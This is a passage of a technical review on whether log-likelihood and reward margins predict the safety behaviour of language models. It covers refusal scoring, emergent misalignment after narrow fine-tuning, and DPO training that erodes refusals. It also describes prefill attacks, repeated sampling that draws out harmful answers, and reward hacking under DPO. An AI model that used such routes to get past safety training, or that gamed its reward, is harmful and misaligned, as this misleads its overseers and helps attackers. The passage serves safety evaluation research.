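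Qwen3-1.7B had the largest change in margin, but it did not become more helpful to attackers. With most of its layers removed, it solved none of the mathematics problems Azizi and colleagues set it and, as they put it, neither refused nor helped. Subtracting the change on harmless prompts still left a change about three times as large as for either Ouro model. A margin can therefore move strongly towards compliance in a model that can no longer write a usable answer. The researchers avoided mistaking this change for greater helpfulness to attackers by checking the model's answers and its mathematics score.

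The sizes of the changes don't match either. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking went from four loops to one, the log of the ratio of refusals to harmful help fell by 3.8 nats, but the margin moved by only 0.44. For Ouro-1.4B, the figures are 1.5 and 0.17. The scores look like averages per token, which would explain why the margins moved only about a ninth as far. The damaged Qwen model gave the complying sentence a score of −13.2, close to the −11.9 that a blind guess among its roughly 150,000 tokens would give for a single token. The decision to comply affects the total once, so averaging would divide its effect by the number of tokens in the sentence.

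The orderings agree that models comply less with harmful prompts than with harmless ones. In all four models at full depth, the complying sentence won less often after harmful prompts, by 7.5 to 35.5 percentage points. The fixed sentences were much less useful for comparing models. At full depth, the complying sentence won on 2.5% to 89.5% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, but the models gave real help on only 3.5% to 8.9%. Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest share of wins and the highest share of real help. The rates of real help are too close together to rank the models reliably, but they clearly differ by less than the fixed sentences suggest.

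Azizi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They use the fixed sentences to compare loop counts, not as an absolute measure of safety, and rely on generated answers for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

### Equal shifts and unequal rates

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained on insecure code may start to praise dictators. The unsafe answers here are usually full replies to ordinary questions, so the safe and unsafe answers in a pair can be much more alike than a refusal and a set of instructions.

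Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, risky financial and reckless extreme-sports advice. They used the token mean to score each copy on fixed pairs of one misaligned and one aligned answer, then subtracted the original model's score, so a positive result means that fine-tuning shifted the model towards the misaligned answer. They also sampled eight answers to each of 168 other prompts and used a judge model to count the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

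| Measure | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on 10 validation pairs, nats per token | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Shift on 50 discovery pairs, nats per token | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Misaligned answers when sampled | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

All three copies moved towards the misaligned answers and often wrote such answers, so the changes agree in direction. The finance copy ranks first on every measure, but its lead of 0.006 on ten validation pairs is not meaningful by itself. The medical copy is ahead of the sports copy on the discovery pairs but almost level with it in sampling.

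A token mean could hardly have shown the difference in rates. An increase from 26.8% to 34.5% raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 0.36 nats. For 200-token answers, this would change the token mean by 0.002, far less than ordinary changes in style would. The prompts also differed between the two measurements. The medical copy wrote both answers in every fixed pair, so its usual wording could affect its own scores differently from those of the other two copies.

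Haseeb and Tahir also measured both quantities on the same nine prompts before and after replacing the output of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the original model's output.

| Measure | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, before → after | 38.9% → 22.9% | 50.7% → 12.5% | 41.7% → 11.1% |
| Margin for the misaligned answer, before → after | −0.009 → −0.066 | 0.013 → −0.107 | −0.022 → −0.122 |

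Both measures fell for all three copies, with the largest falls in the finance copy and the smallest in the medical copy. This is the best agreement in the study, though it covers only nine prompts and three closely related models. The interventions also differed, because the researchers replaced five heads for the generated answers and three for the margins. Before the intervention, the copies ranked differently by margin and by rate. The sports copy had the lowest margin but the second-highest rate.

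### Length-matched pairs that still disagree

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a pair of answers for each question, one that a judge had rated misaligned and an aligned one of about the same length. The score is again the misaligned answer's log-likelihood minus the aligned one's.

Nadaf fine-tuned some copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and others on nearly identical code presented as teaching material for a security course. In the study that discovered emergent misalignment, the educational framing removed most of the broad misbehaviour, so the insecure-code models should misbehave more than the educational ones.

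The margin showed this ordering from the first training update. Nadaf calculated how far that update would move the margin for each of 75 groups of prompts. Insecure code moved it further towards misalignment than educational code in 69% of the groups, although the average difference was only about 7% of the movement that the two shared. These first-step movements also predicted how far each group's margin would move during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 over up to 375 steps.

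The ordering in the generated answers was, if anything, the reverse of what was expected. Nadaf sampled 400 answers from each model and had a judge rate them. The judge rated none of the original model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure-code models and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational ones.

The high correlations don't conflict with this, because the early reading and the later margin both come from the same fixed answers. A researcher could predict that margin perfectly without knowing what the model will write. Nadaf notes that the early reading mostly predicts how easily a group's margin moves under either kind of training.

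The answers were matched for length, so neither can be much longer than the other, and something else about the texts must affect the margin. Another of Nadaf's results supports this. The first update on ordinary, harmless chat pointed more strongly towards the misaligned answers (cosine similarity 0.023) than the first update on insecure code (0.019). Scrambling the links between prompts and answers in the insecure-code data gave 0.032. Training on any real text seems to raise this margin, perhaps because it makes some feature of the misaligned answers' style more probable.

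Length-matched pairs remove only one cause of disagreement between the margin and the judge's ratings. The judge could also be a cause. Its ratings fell on only about ten distinct values, so the count of misaligned answers depended largely on how often it gave one particular number. The rates correspond to 7 to 32 answers out of 400, all to the same eight questions. Nadaf treats the margin as the main measure partly for these reasons, but neither the judge's flaws nor anything else in this comparison shows that the margin tracks behaviour.

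### From an opening to a whole answer

Scoring only the opening of a refusal avoids most of the length problem, because wording differences can't add up much over a few tokens. How well this score predicts what a model writes then depends on how often the opening determines the rest of the answer.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log-probability of "I can't" as its refusal score. Most of the model's refusals open with that phrase, but when a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, the answered prompt scored higher about a quarter of the time. The AUROC, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.764.

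Treating a low log-probability of "I can't" as a sign of compliance would have misclassified many refusals. The researchers predicted this score from the model's internal features, and a threshold of about −28 nats best separated the harmful prompts the model refused from those it answered. They explain that the log-probability is low even for prompts the model refuses. But −28 corresponds to less than one chance in a trillion, which is hard to reconcile with how often the model uses the phrase. The regression may have distorted the scale, or the researchers may have scored the phrase in a slightly different prompt format from the one in which the model wrote its answers.

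In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless instructions to raise the probability that a model assigned to a fixed refusal sentence. They treated that probability as only a proxy for the model's behaviour, so they also looked for refusals in the answers it generated.

An opening score can also mislead when a model starts to refuse and then helps. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful programming examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal and counted the answers that began as refusals but later became harmful.

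| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Refusal openings followed by harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

A higher initial probability went with fewer harmful continuations, so the ordering is weakly right. But an evaluator who treated a probability above 0.6 as a refusal would have passed 100 of these requests, at least 74 of which ended in harmful text. First-token scores were correct for the invented models because the first token fully determined whether those models refused, which was not true of this fine-tuned model.

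Such a mismatch may be rare in models that haven't been trained on harmful data. In the same paper, Tian and colleagues made refusal openings less likely by altering the Qwen model's internal activations, and the share of harmful answers to 30 requests rose from about 10% to 63%, so the opening and the outcome moved together. The risk is greatest when an evaluator uses an opening score to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model, because the fine-tuning may have changed how the opening relates to the rest of the answer.

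A score can cover the whole answer if it is computed at each position as the model writes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* compares the scores of compliance words and refusal words at each position and averages the difference over the generated answer. This average reached an AUROC of 0.932. Unlike a score on the opening alone, it can register a turn from refusal to compliance halfway through. However, the model has to generate an answer first, and skipping that step is the main saving likelihood scores offer. The models and prompts also differ from those used for the 0.764 result, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the benefit of scoring the whole answer.

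### Sampling temperature

Even a perfect log-likelihood describes only one way of running the model. Most software lets the operator set a temperature $T$, which changes the probability of each possible next token $v$ to

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

Researchers normally compute log-likelihoods at $T = 1$, where the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most probable tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches zero. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

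Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, with probability 0.99, or complies, with probability 0.01. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, so the model complies 0.14% of the time at $T = 0.7$, 1% at $T = 1$ and 9.1% at $T = 2$. With greedy decoding, it never complies. The margin computed at $T = 1$ is the same in all four cases.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples per prompt at $T = 2$. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals (84.0% to 97.9% across the models). For 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer rather than a refusal.

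If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten draws, but the observed shares are lower. Some of the lost refusals were probably incoherent text, and the others may have clustered on prompts where the model was already close to answering. For those prompts, a margin near zero might be a useful warning, though Howard and colleagues did not test this.

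A non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful, and few operators run a model at $T = 2$, but temperature also matters at more ordinary settings. Azizi and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at $T = 0.7$ with three random seeds. At full depth, the rate of harmful help from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was 6.8% with sampling and 3.8% with greedy decoding. At one loop, it was 33.2% with sampling and 62.2% with greedy decoding, though many answers at that setting were too broken to count. Ranking the loop counts by refusal gap gave the same order for every seed, so temperature changed the rate of harmful help much more than it changed the comparison between loop counts.

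A mismatch between a margin and a refusal rate can thus arise, even when both are measured correctly, because the evaluator generated answers greedily or used a sampler that discards improbable tokens. The number of samples also matters. Angell and colleagues found that a model can refuse nearly every harmful question in its single greedy answer and still produce a harmful answer to most of them at least once in 10,000 draws.

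### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The probability of an answer $y$ is then an average over all the traces $z$ that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

If a researcher places a fixed answer directly after the prompt, the score leaves out the average over the reasoning the model might write first. The score then describes a model that answers without thinking, and the operator may never run the model that way.

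Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the reasoning trace affects the answer. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored how far each answer complied on a scale from 0 to 1. In all four models, answers to the same prompt varied substantially less when they followed the same trace, which would not happen if the outcome were settled before the reasoning began. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the outcome. The figure is this low partly because the model refused most prompts whatever the trace contained.

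For some prompts, a few words of reasoning were enough to change whether the model complied. When a user asked for instruction in identity theft and the first sentence of the trace described the model itself trying to figure out how someone might do this, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied almost fully, with an average score of 0.98 over 15 answers. When the first sentence said that someone was asking how to do it, the average was 0.00. The same sentences had similar effects on a second model trained on the same teacher's output. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose such prompts because the outcome varied so much between traces, so these results don't show what usually happens. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually over the trace.

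These results show that a score taken after one trace is unreliable. Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 0.99 after 60% of its traces and 0.01 after the other 40%. It refuses about 60% of the time, so its true log-odds of refusal are about 0.4, but a score taken after one sampled trace would be either +4.6 or −4.6. Averaging the probabilities over many traces would give the right refusal rate, but the researcher would have to generate those traces, which usually takes most of the computation that a likelihood score is meant to save.

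The common shortcut is to insert an empty reasoning block, so that the next token belongs to the answer. *Represented but misread* (2026), which isn't about safety, does this when it asks models whether a person or an AI wrote a text and compares the log-probabilities of the two one-word replies. It also records the combined probability of the two replies and leaves conditions below 30% out of its statistical comparisons. This check catches cases where the model would write neither reply, but it doesn't show whether the model would have chosen differently after thinking.

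An empty block may also affect refusals. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compares models with reasoning switched on and off, and reports that the empty block helps to distinguish refusal from compliance. With reasoning off, some attention heads focused on the empty block when the model processed harmful requests, and interventions on those heads indicated that they support refusal. A margin computed after an empty block could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with reasoning on.

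Reasoning does not always change how often a model refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with and without reasoning, and finds that the rate of explicit non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The wording of refusals did change in Qwen3-32B, where bare refusals fell from 18.3% to 8.9% and refusals with an ethical justification rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

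A shift like this moves a margin even if the refusal rate stays the same. When bare refusals become half as common among all refusals, the probability of any particular one falls by about half on average, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.7 nats. The margin would then fall if the safe answer were "I can't help with that", but it might rise if the safe answer were an explanatory refusal.

The fixed sentences may have failed for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking because the model normally reasons before it replies, and the measurement generated no reasoning. In a published example with one loop, the reasoning trace includes a statement that insider trading is illegal and a plan to avoid giving instructions, but the reply outlines the steps. Scoring two fixed sentences without that trace could miss the change. This explanation is incomplete, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking also reasons before it replies, yet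 its margin moved in the right direction.

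## Does a growing margin in training mean safer output?

A growing margin during preference training doesn't show that a model's output is getting safer. The loss depends only on how far the probabilities of two given texts have moved relative to each other since training began, so it can fall while the model's answers stay the same or get worse.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with refusal A 45% of the time, responds with a differently worded refusal B 45% of the time, and complies 10% of the time. A developer trains it using DPO ($\beta = 0.1$), with A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. The table shows three models that this training could produce.

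| Model | Refusal A | Refusal B | Compliance | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Refuses as often | 85.7% | 4.3% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Refuses less | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.30 |
| Refuses more | 95% | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.30 |

All three trained models are about 20 times as likely to give A as B, so they have the same loss, 0.55, down from 0.69 before training. Each also has a reward accuracy of 100% on this pair. But one complies 79% of the time, and another almost never does.

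The theory behind DPO doesn't tell us whether a growing margin means safer output. At the optimum, an answer's probability depends on its reward, but these data never compare complying with refusing, so they don't constrain the reward for complying. In practice, the compliance rate depends on how the weight changes that widen the margin between A and B affect the model's other answers.

### A preference for "No" that raised "Yes"

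The margin can grow even when training makes the preferred answer less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected answer falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement. Other researchers had already noticed it and blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the number of tokens in each answer. Razin and colleagues showed that it happens even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers.

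Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
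| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

The largest of these falls was harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability from "Yes" to versions of the word with different capitalization or a leading space, so the model still agreed with the statement. The harmful shifts came from pairs of tokens with nearly the same meaning.

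This happens because a model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step on a pair of one-token responses moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The score of every token in the vocabulary then rises or falls depending on how well its vector lines up with that difference.

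For example, suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which is less negative and plainer. The dot product of this difference is 0 with "No", −2 with "Never" and 2 with "Yes". If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", a step of twice this difference leaves it at 24% "No", 0.05% "Never" and 76% "Yes". The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 4 nats, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

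These vectors are invented, but Razin and colleagues proved that, in general, the more closely the paired tokens' vectors align, the more probability the preferred token tends to lose in a small training step. Their analysis also lets the tokens' own vectors change. Length has no effect here because both answers have one token.

### Training on two refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and sampled two answers from each model to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled the answers. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs and kept the rest for testing.

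On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Because the models already refused so often, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. These pairs repeat the "No" over "Never" experiment with whole answers. As training lowered the loss, preferred refusals became less likely, and some of their probability shifted to harmful answers. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so poor choices by the reward model probably did not cause the shift.

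The refusal rate dropped when the researchers trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained them only on pairs of two non-refusals. By contrast, training on SORRY-Bench's human-labelled answers, which came from a varied set of models, raised the probability of the preferred answers and did not reduce refusals.

A model's own answers can make good training data. In *More is Less*, training on pairs made only from such answers gave the lowest attack success rates. This may be because a reward model chose the best and worst answers from a larger pool, which would tend to leave fewer near-identical pairs.

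### Predicting displacement, with and without length

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h_t^+$ be the vector that the model computes just before it predicts token $t$ of the preferred answer, and $h_t^-$ the corresponding vector for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_t h_t^+,\; \sum_t h_t^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_t h_t^+ \Big\|^2.$$

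The score is high when the rejected answer's summed vector points in the same direction as the preferred answer's and has a large enough magnitude to outweigh the second term. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data.

The researchers sorted UltraFeedback's general chat pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The log-probability of the preferred answers rose for low-scoring groups but fell for high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the answers' final vectors, barely predicted these changes.

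The CHES score also depends on length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between the vectors of different answers were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected answer tend to raise the score. As a rough approximation, suppose that every pair of vectors, within or between answers, has the same dot product $a$. Then

$$\text{CHES} \approx a\, n^+ (n^- - n^+).$$

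For a 15-token refusal preferred to a 300-token harmful answer, this is $4{,}275a$, even though the two answers have very different meanings. Reversing the preference gives $-85{,}500a$. Averaging each answer's vectors instead of summing them would give zero in both cases.

Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version of the score to filter the SORRY-Bench data. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, as expected from the theory. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but when they kept more, DPO lowered the refusal rate again. Less data can also mean less training, which might have made the drop smaller but would not have raised the refusal rate above its starting level.

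They also added a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. This also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

A longer rejected answer may well make displacement worse, since it adds more terms that can lower the preferred answer's likelihood. The UltraFeedback experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the groups differed in both length and similarity. Length can't be the whole cause, because displacement also occurred with one-token answers. It is also unlikely to explain the lost refusals, since two refusals from the same model probably have similar lengths.

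Later researchers have tried to limit displacement by changing the loss instead of the data. Im and colleagues added a penalty to DPO that reduces how far both answers' probabilities can fall together, but they reported a gain on chat benchmarks, not safety tests.

### A margin of 1.03 and no refusals

A model can also fail to become safer even when its preferred answers become more likely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to train a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. The most informative attempt, from the model's first generation, paired good refusals with rejected answers that were harmful and written by the model itself.

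With a low learning rate and 24 training steps, the reward margin barely moved. With a higher learning rate and 153 steps, it reached 1.03 and reward accuracy came close to 100%, but the model still refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%, which is still far below what one would expect from the reward accuracy.

A reward margin has no maximum, so the margin of 1.03 that Menezes and colleagues call perfect could still grow. At that margin, the loss had fallen by only a little more than half, from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31. High reward accuracy is even easier to reach, because it requires only that each margin be above zero.

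Since $\beta$ was 0.1, a reward margin of 1.03 means that the log-likelihood margin had grown by 10.3 nats. The preferred answers, which were refusals, had an average implicit reward of 0.85, so they gained 8.5 nats and became about 5,000 times as likely as before. This is therefore not likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers become less likely. The harmful answers lost only 1.8 nats.

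The most likely explanation is that the model's initial tendency to comply was too strong for a shift of 10 nats to overcome. Menezes and colleagues suggest something similar, but nobody measured that tendency directly, so this is an inference. The explanation also seems incomplete. If all 10.3 nats had applied to the choice between refusing and complying, even a model that initially refused one request in 1,000 would have ended up refusing 97% of them. To stay below 50%, it would have had to start by refusing fewer than about one in 30,000.

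Some of the shift probably changed how refusals are worded rather than whether the model refuses. If the refusals had 30 tokens each, a gain of about 0.28 nats per token would account for the full 8.5 nats, and most of those tokens come after the model has begun to refuse. Longer refusals would need a smaller gain per token. The training may also have failed to carry over to new requests.

Supervised training on refusals did work. In the second generation, Menezes and colleagues trained the model to predict the text of 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data. Its refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests was roughly 1–3% before this step and 97.2% after it. This shows that a model of this size and design could learn to refuse. It doesn't show that the loss alone caused the difference in results, because the data and the starting model also differed from those in the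 DPO attempt.

### Why rankings rarely change

Reward accuracy near 100% can also coexist with a model that still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues worked out when this happens. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a gap of 10 nats, to 0.007 for 50 nats and to 0.00005 for 100 nats. Length alone can create such gaps. If the preferred answer has 100 more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-likelihood by 0.5 nats, it starts 50 nats behind. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

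One study trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and followed 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly.

Even perfect training may leave some rankings wrong. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer one answer, optimal training multiplies the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. When 80% prefer it and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $4^{10}$, about a million, or 13.9 nats. A preferred answer that starts 50 nats behind because of its length would still be about 36 nats behind after training. That wrong ranking would not be evidence that the model behaves badly.

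But length doesn't account for most of the errors. Four chat models reached only 40% to 42% on the AlpacaFarm data with summed scores, while Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically give them 93% to 99% on the same answers, with the same differences in length.

In safety data with short refusals, the problem is often reversed, because ranking accuracy may start near 100%, as it would for Model A.

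### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with the quality of the model's answers. At different points in training, they sampled 500 answers from Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare them with another model's answers. Early on, while the weights were still close to the reference model's, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so a check for ordinary overfitting would have missed the problem.

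A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained nine models with different weights on the reference model's term in the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when that term had more influence. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability that a model gets from pretraining. The win rates measured overall answer quality, so the experiment doesn't show that safety would change in the same way.

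Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They start from two requirements. If a model only ever gives one answer, its score should rise with the probability that people prefer that answer to a competitor's. And if a model gives several answers, each should count in proportion to how often the model gives it, with prompts and the competitor's answers weighted in the same way. They prove that only scores of the form

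$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

meet both requirements. Here $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_0$ is the competitor and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy don't meet the requirement about frequency, because they give equal weight to fixed pairs of answers that the model may almost never write. Win rate differs among the three models with equal loss. If people always prefer refusal A to refusal B and either refusal to compliance, and split evenly between identical answers, the model that refuses less has a win rate of 20% against the original model, the one that refuses as often has 68%, and the one that refuses more has 75%.

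Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, even if new pairs are generated from the model throughout training so that they match what it writes. They recommend using win rates, not the loss, to choose which version of a trained model to keep.

The argument concerns how to evaluate a model and doesn't establish which training method works best. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning, which optimizes a form of win rate directly, did much worse than theory predicted because the optimization was difficult. Whether a higher win rate means safer output also depends on the judges' preferences. If judges reward helpful answers to dangerous questions, a model can raise its win rate by becoming more dangerous.

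### Similar accuracy, different safety

An experiment in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows how much ranking accuracy can miss in safety training. It compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents training pairs from easy to hard. Both were tested on three open models with their safety training removed, so each model had to learn to refuse again.

A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, and harder pairs are added gradually within each stage. At the start of every new stage, the current model becomes the reference model.

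The table shows ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data and the average share of harmful answers on three other safety benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues call the ranking accuracy "reward accuracy", but they calculate it without the reference model because that model changes between stages.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, curriculum | Harmful answers, ordinary DPO | Harmful answers, curriculum |
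|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.9% | 90.0% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.1% | 88.8% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 83.6% | 85.3% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

Accuracy rose by one to three points, while the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. Accuracy also predicted safety poorly across models. Yi had the lowest accuracy under both methods but gave the fewest harmful answers, perhaps partly because it was the safest of the three before training. The harmful-answer rates come from different kinds of prompts, which may explain some of the mismatch.

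The log-likelihood margin was about 2.5 times as large as under ordinary DPO for all three models, so here margin and safety improved together. Both methods scored the same held-out pairs, so differences in answer length can't explain the gap in margin.

Changing the reference model probably helped the margin grow. When a new stage begins, the current model and the reference model are identical, so every reward margin returns to zero and each pair's weight in the gradient returns to 0.5. Pairs that no longer had much effect can then change the model again. Kumar and colleagues saw the margin jump at these points and attribute the jumps to the harder pairs in each new stage.

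They also measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 nats per token with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum, or roughly 270 and 730 nats in total. Even a large rise in the refusal rate would add only a few nats to the margin, so most of the margin must come from something other than more frequent refusals.

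That extra margin may still matter for safety. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, so training that only makes the model unlikely to start such an answer offers little protection. The curriculum cut the attack's success rate from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower probabilities of later tokens, which is plausible, but they did not test that explanation separately.

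A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a larger margin doesn't always go with safer answers. With half the training data, the curriculum still increased the margin faster than ordinary DPO did with all the data. The Llama model trained this way was safer than the one trained with ordinary DPO, but the Qwen model was less safe. Each result comes from a single training run. In the main experiment, the researchers had to shorten the curriculum for Yi because longer training slightly lowered the quality of its answers.

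### What the pairs compare

A margin can't measure safety if the preferred answers aren't safe. Before training, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the answers in two popular datasets. It classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The label only marks the safer of two answers, so a preferred answer can still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, it classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

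In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their results were mixed, and unsafe preferred answers may help explain why. After 1,000 steps, the implicit reward surged and stayed high while the loss plunged and became erratic, which they read as a sign of reward hacking. Compared with supervised training alone, DPO lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 28.0% to 25.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 22.4% to 10.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but raised it slightly for Llama 2 13B, from 25.0% to 25.7%. They show only one reward curve for ordinary DPO, so we can't compare the surge with each model's change in safety.

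Kim, Kim and colleagues (*SafeDPO*, 2026) directly tested whether the choice of pairs matters more than the size of the margin. They started with pairs of answers labelled by which was more helpful. If the more helpful answer was unsafe and the other was safe, they swapped the labels. If both were unsafe, they dropped the pair. They also added a constant $\Delta$ to the loss, so that a safe answer had to beat an unsafe one by a larger margin before the pair's effect on training weakened.

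With the reordered pairs, about 97% of the model's sampled answers were harmless according to a separate cost model. Human raters gave its answers an average safety score of 0.943 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the model before DPO. The harmless share was already high with $\Delta = 0$ and stayed high at every value up to 20. Adding the same constant to ordinary DPO did not make it comparably safe.

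Removing the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe, without swapping any pairs, wasn't enough either. On the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a model trained that way gave harmless answers only 26.5% of the time, compared with 100% for SafeDPO. The swapped pairs teach the model to choose a safe answer over a more helpful but unsafe one, which is the choice a harmful request usually presents.

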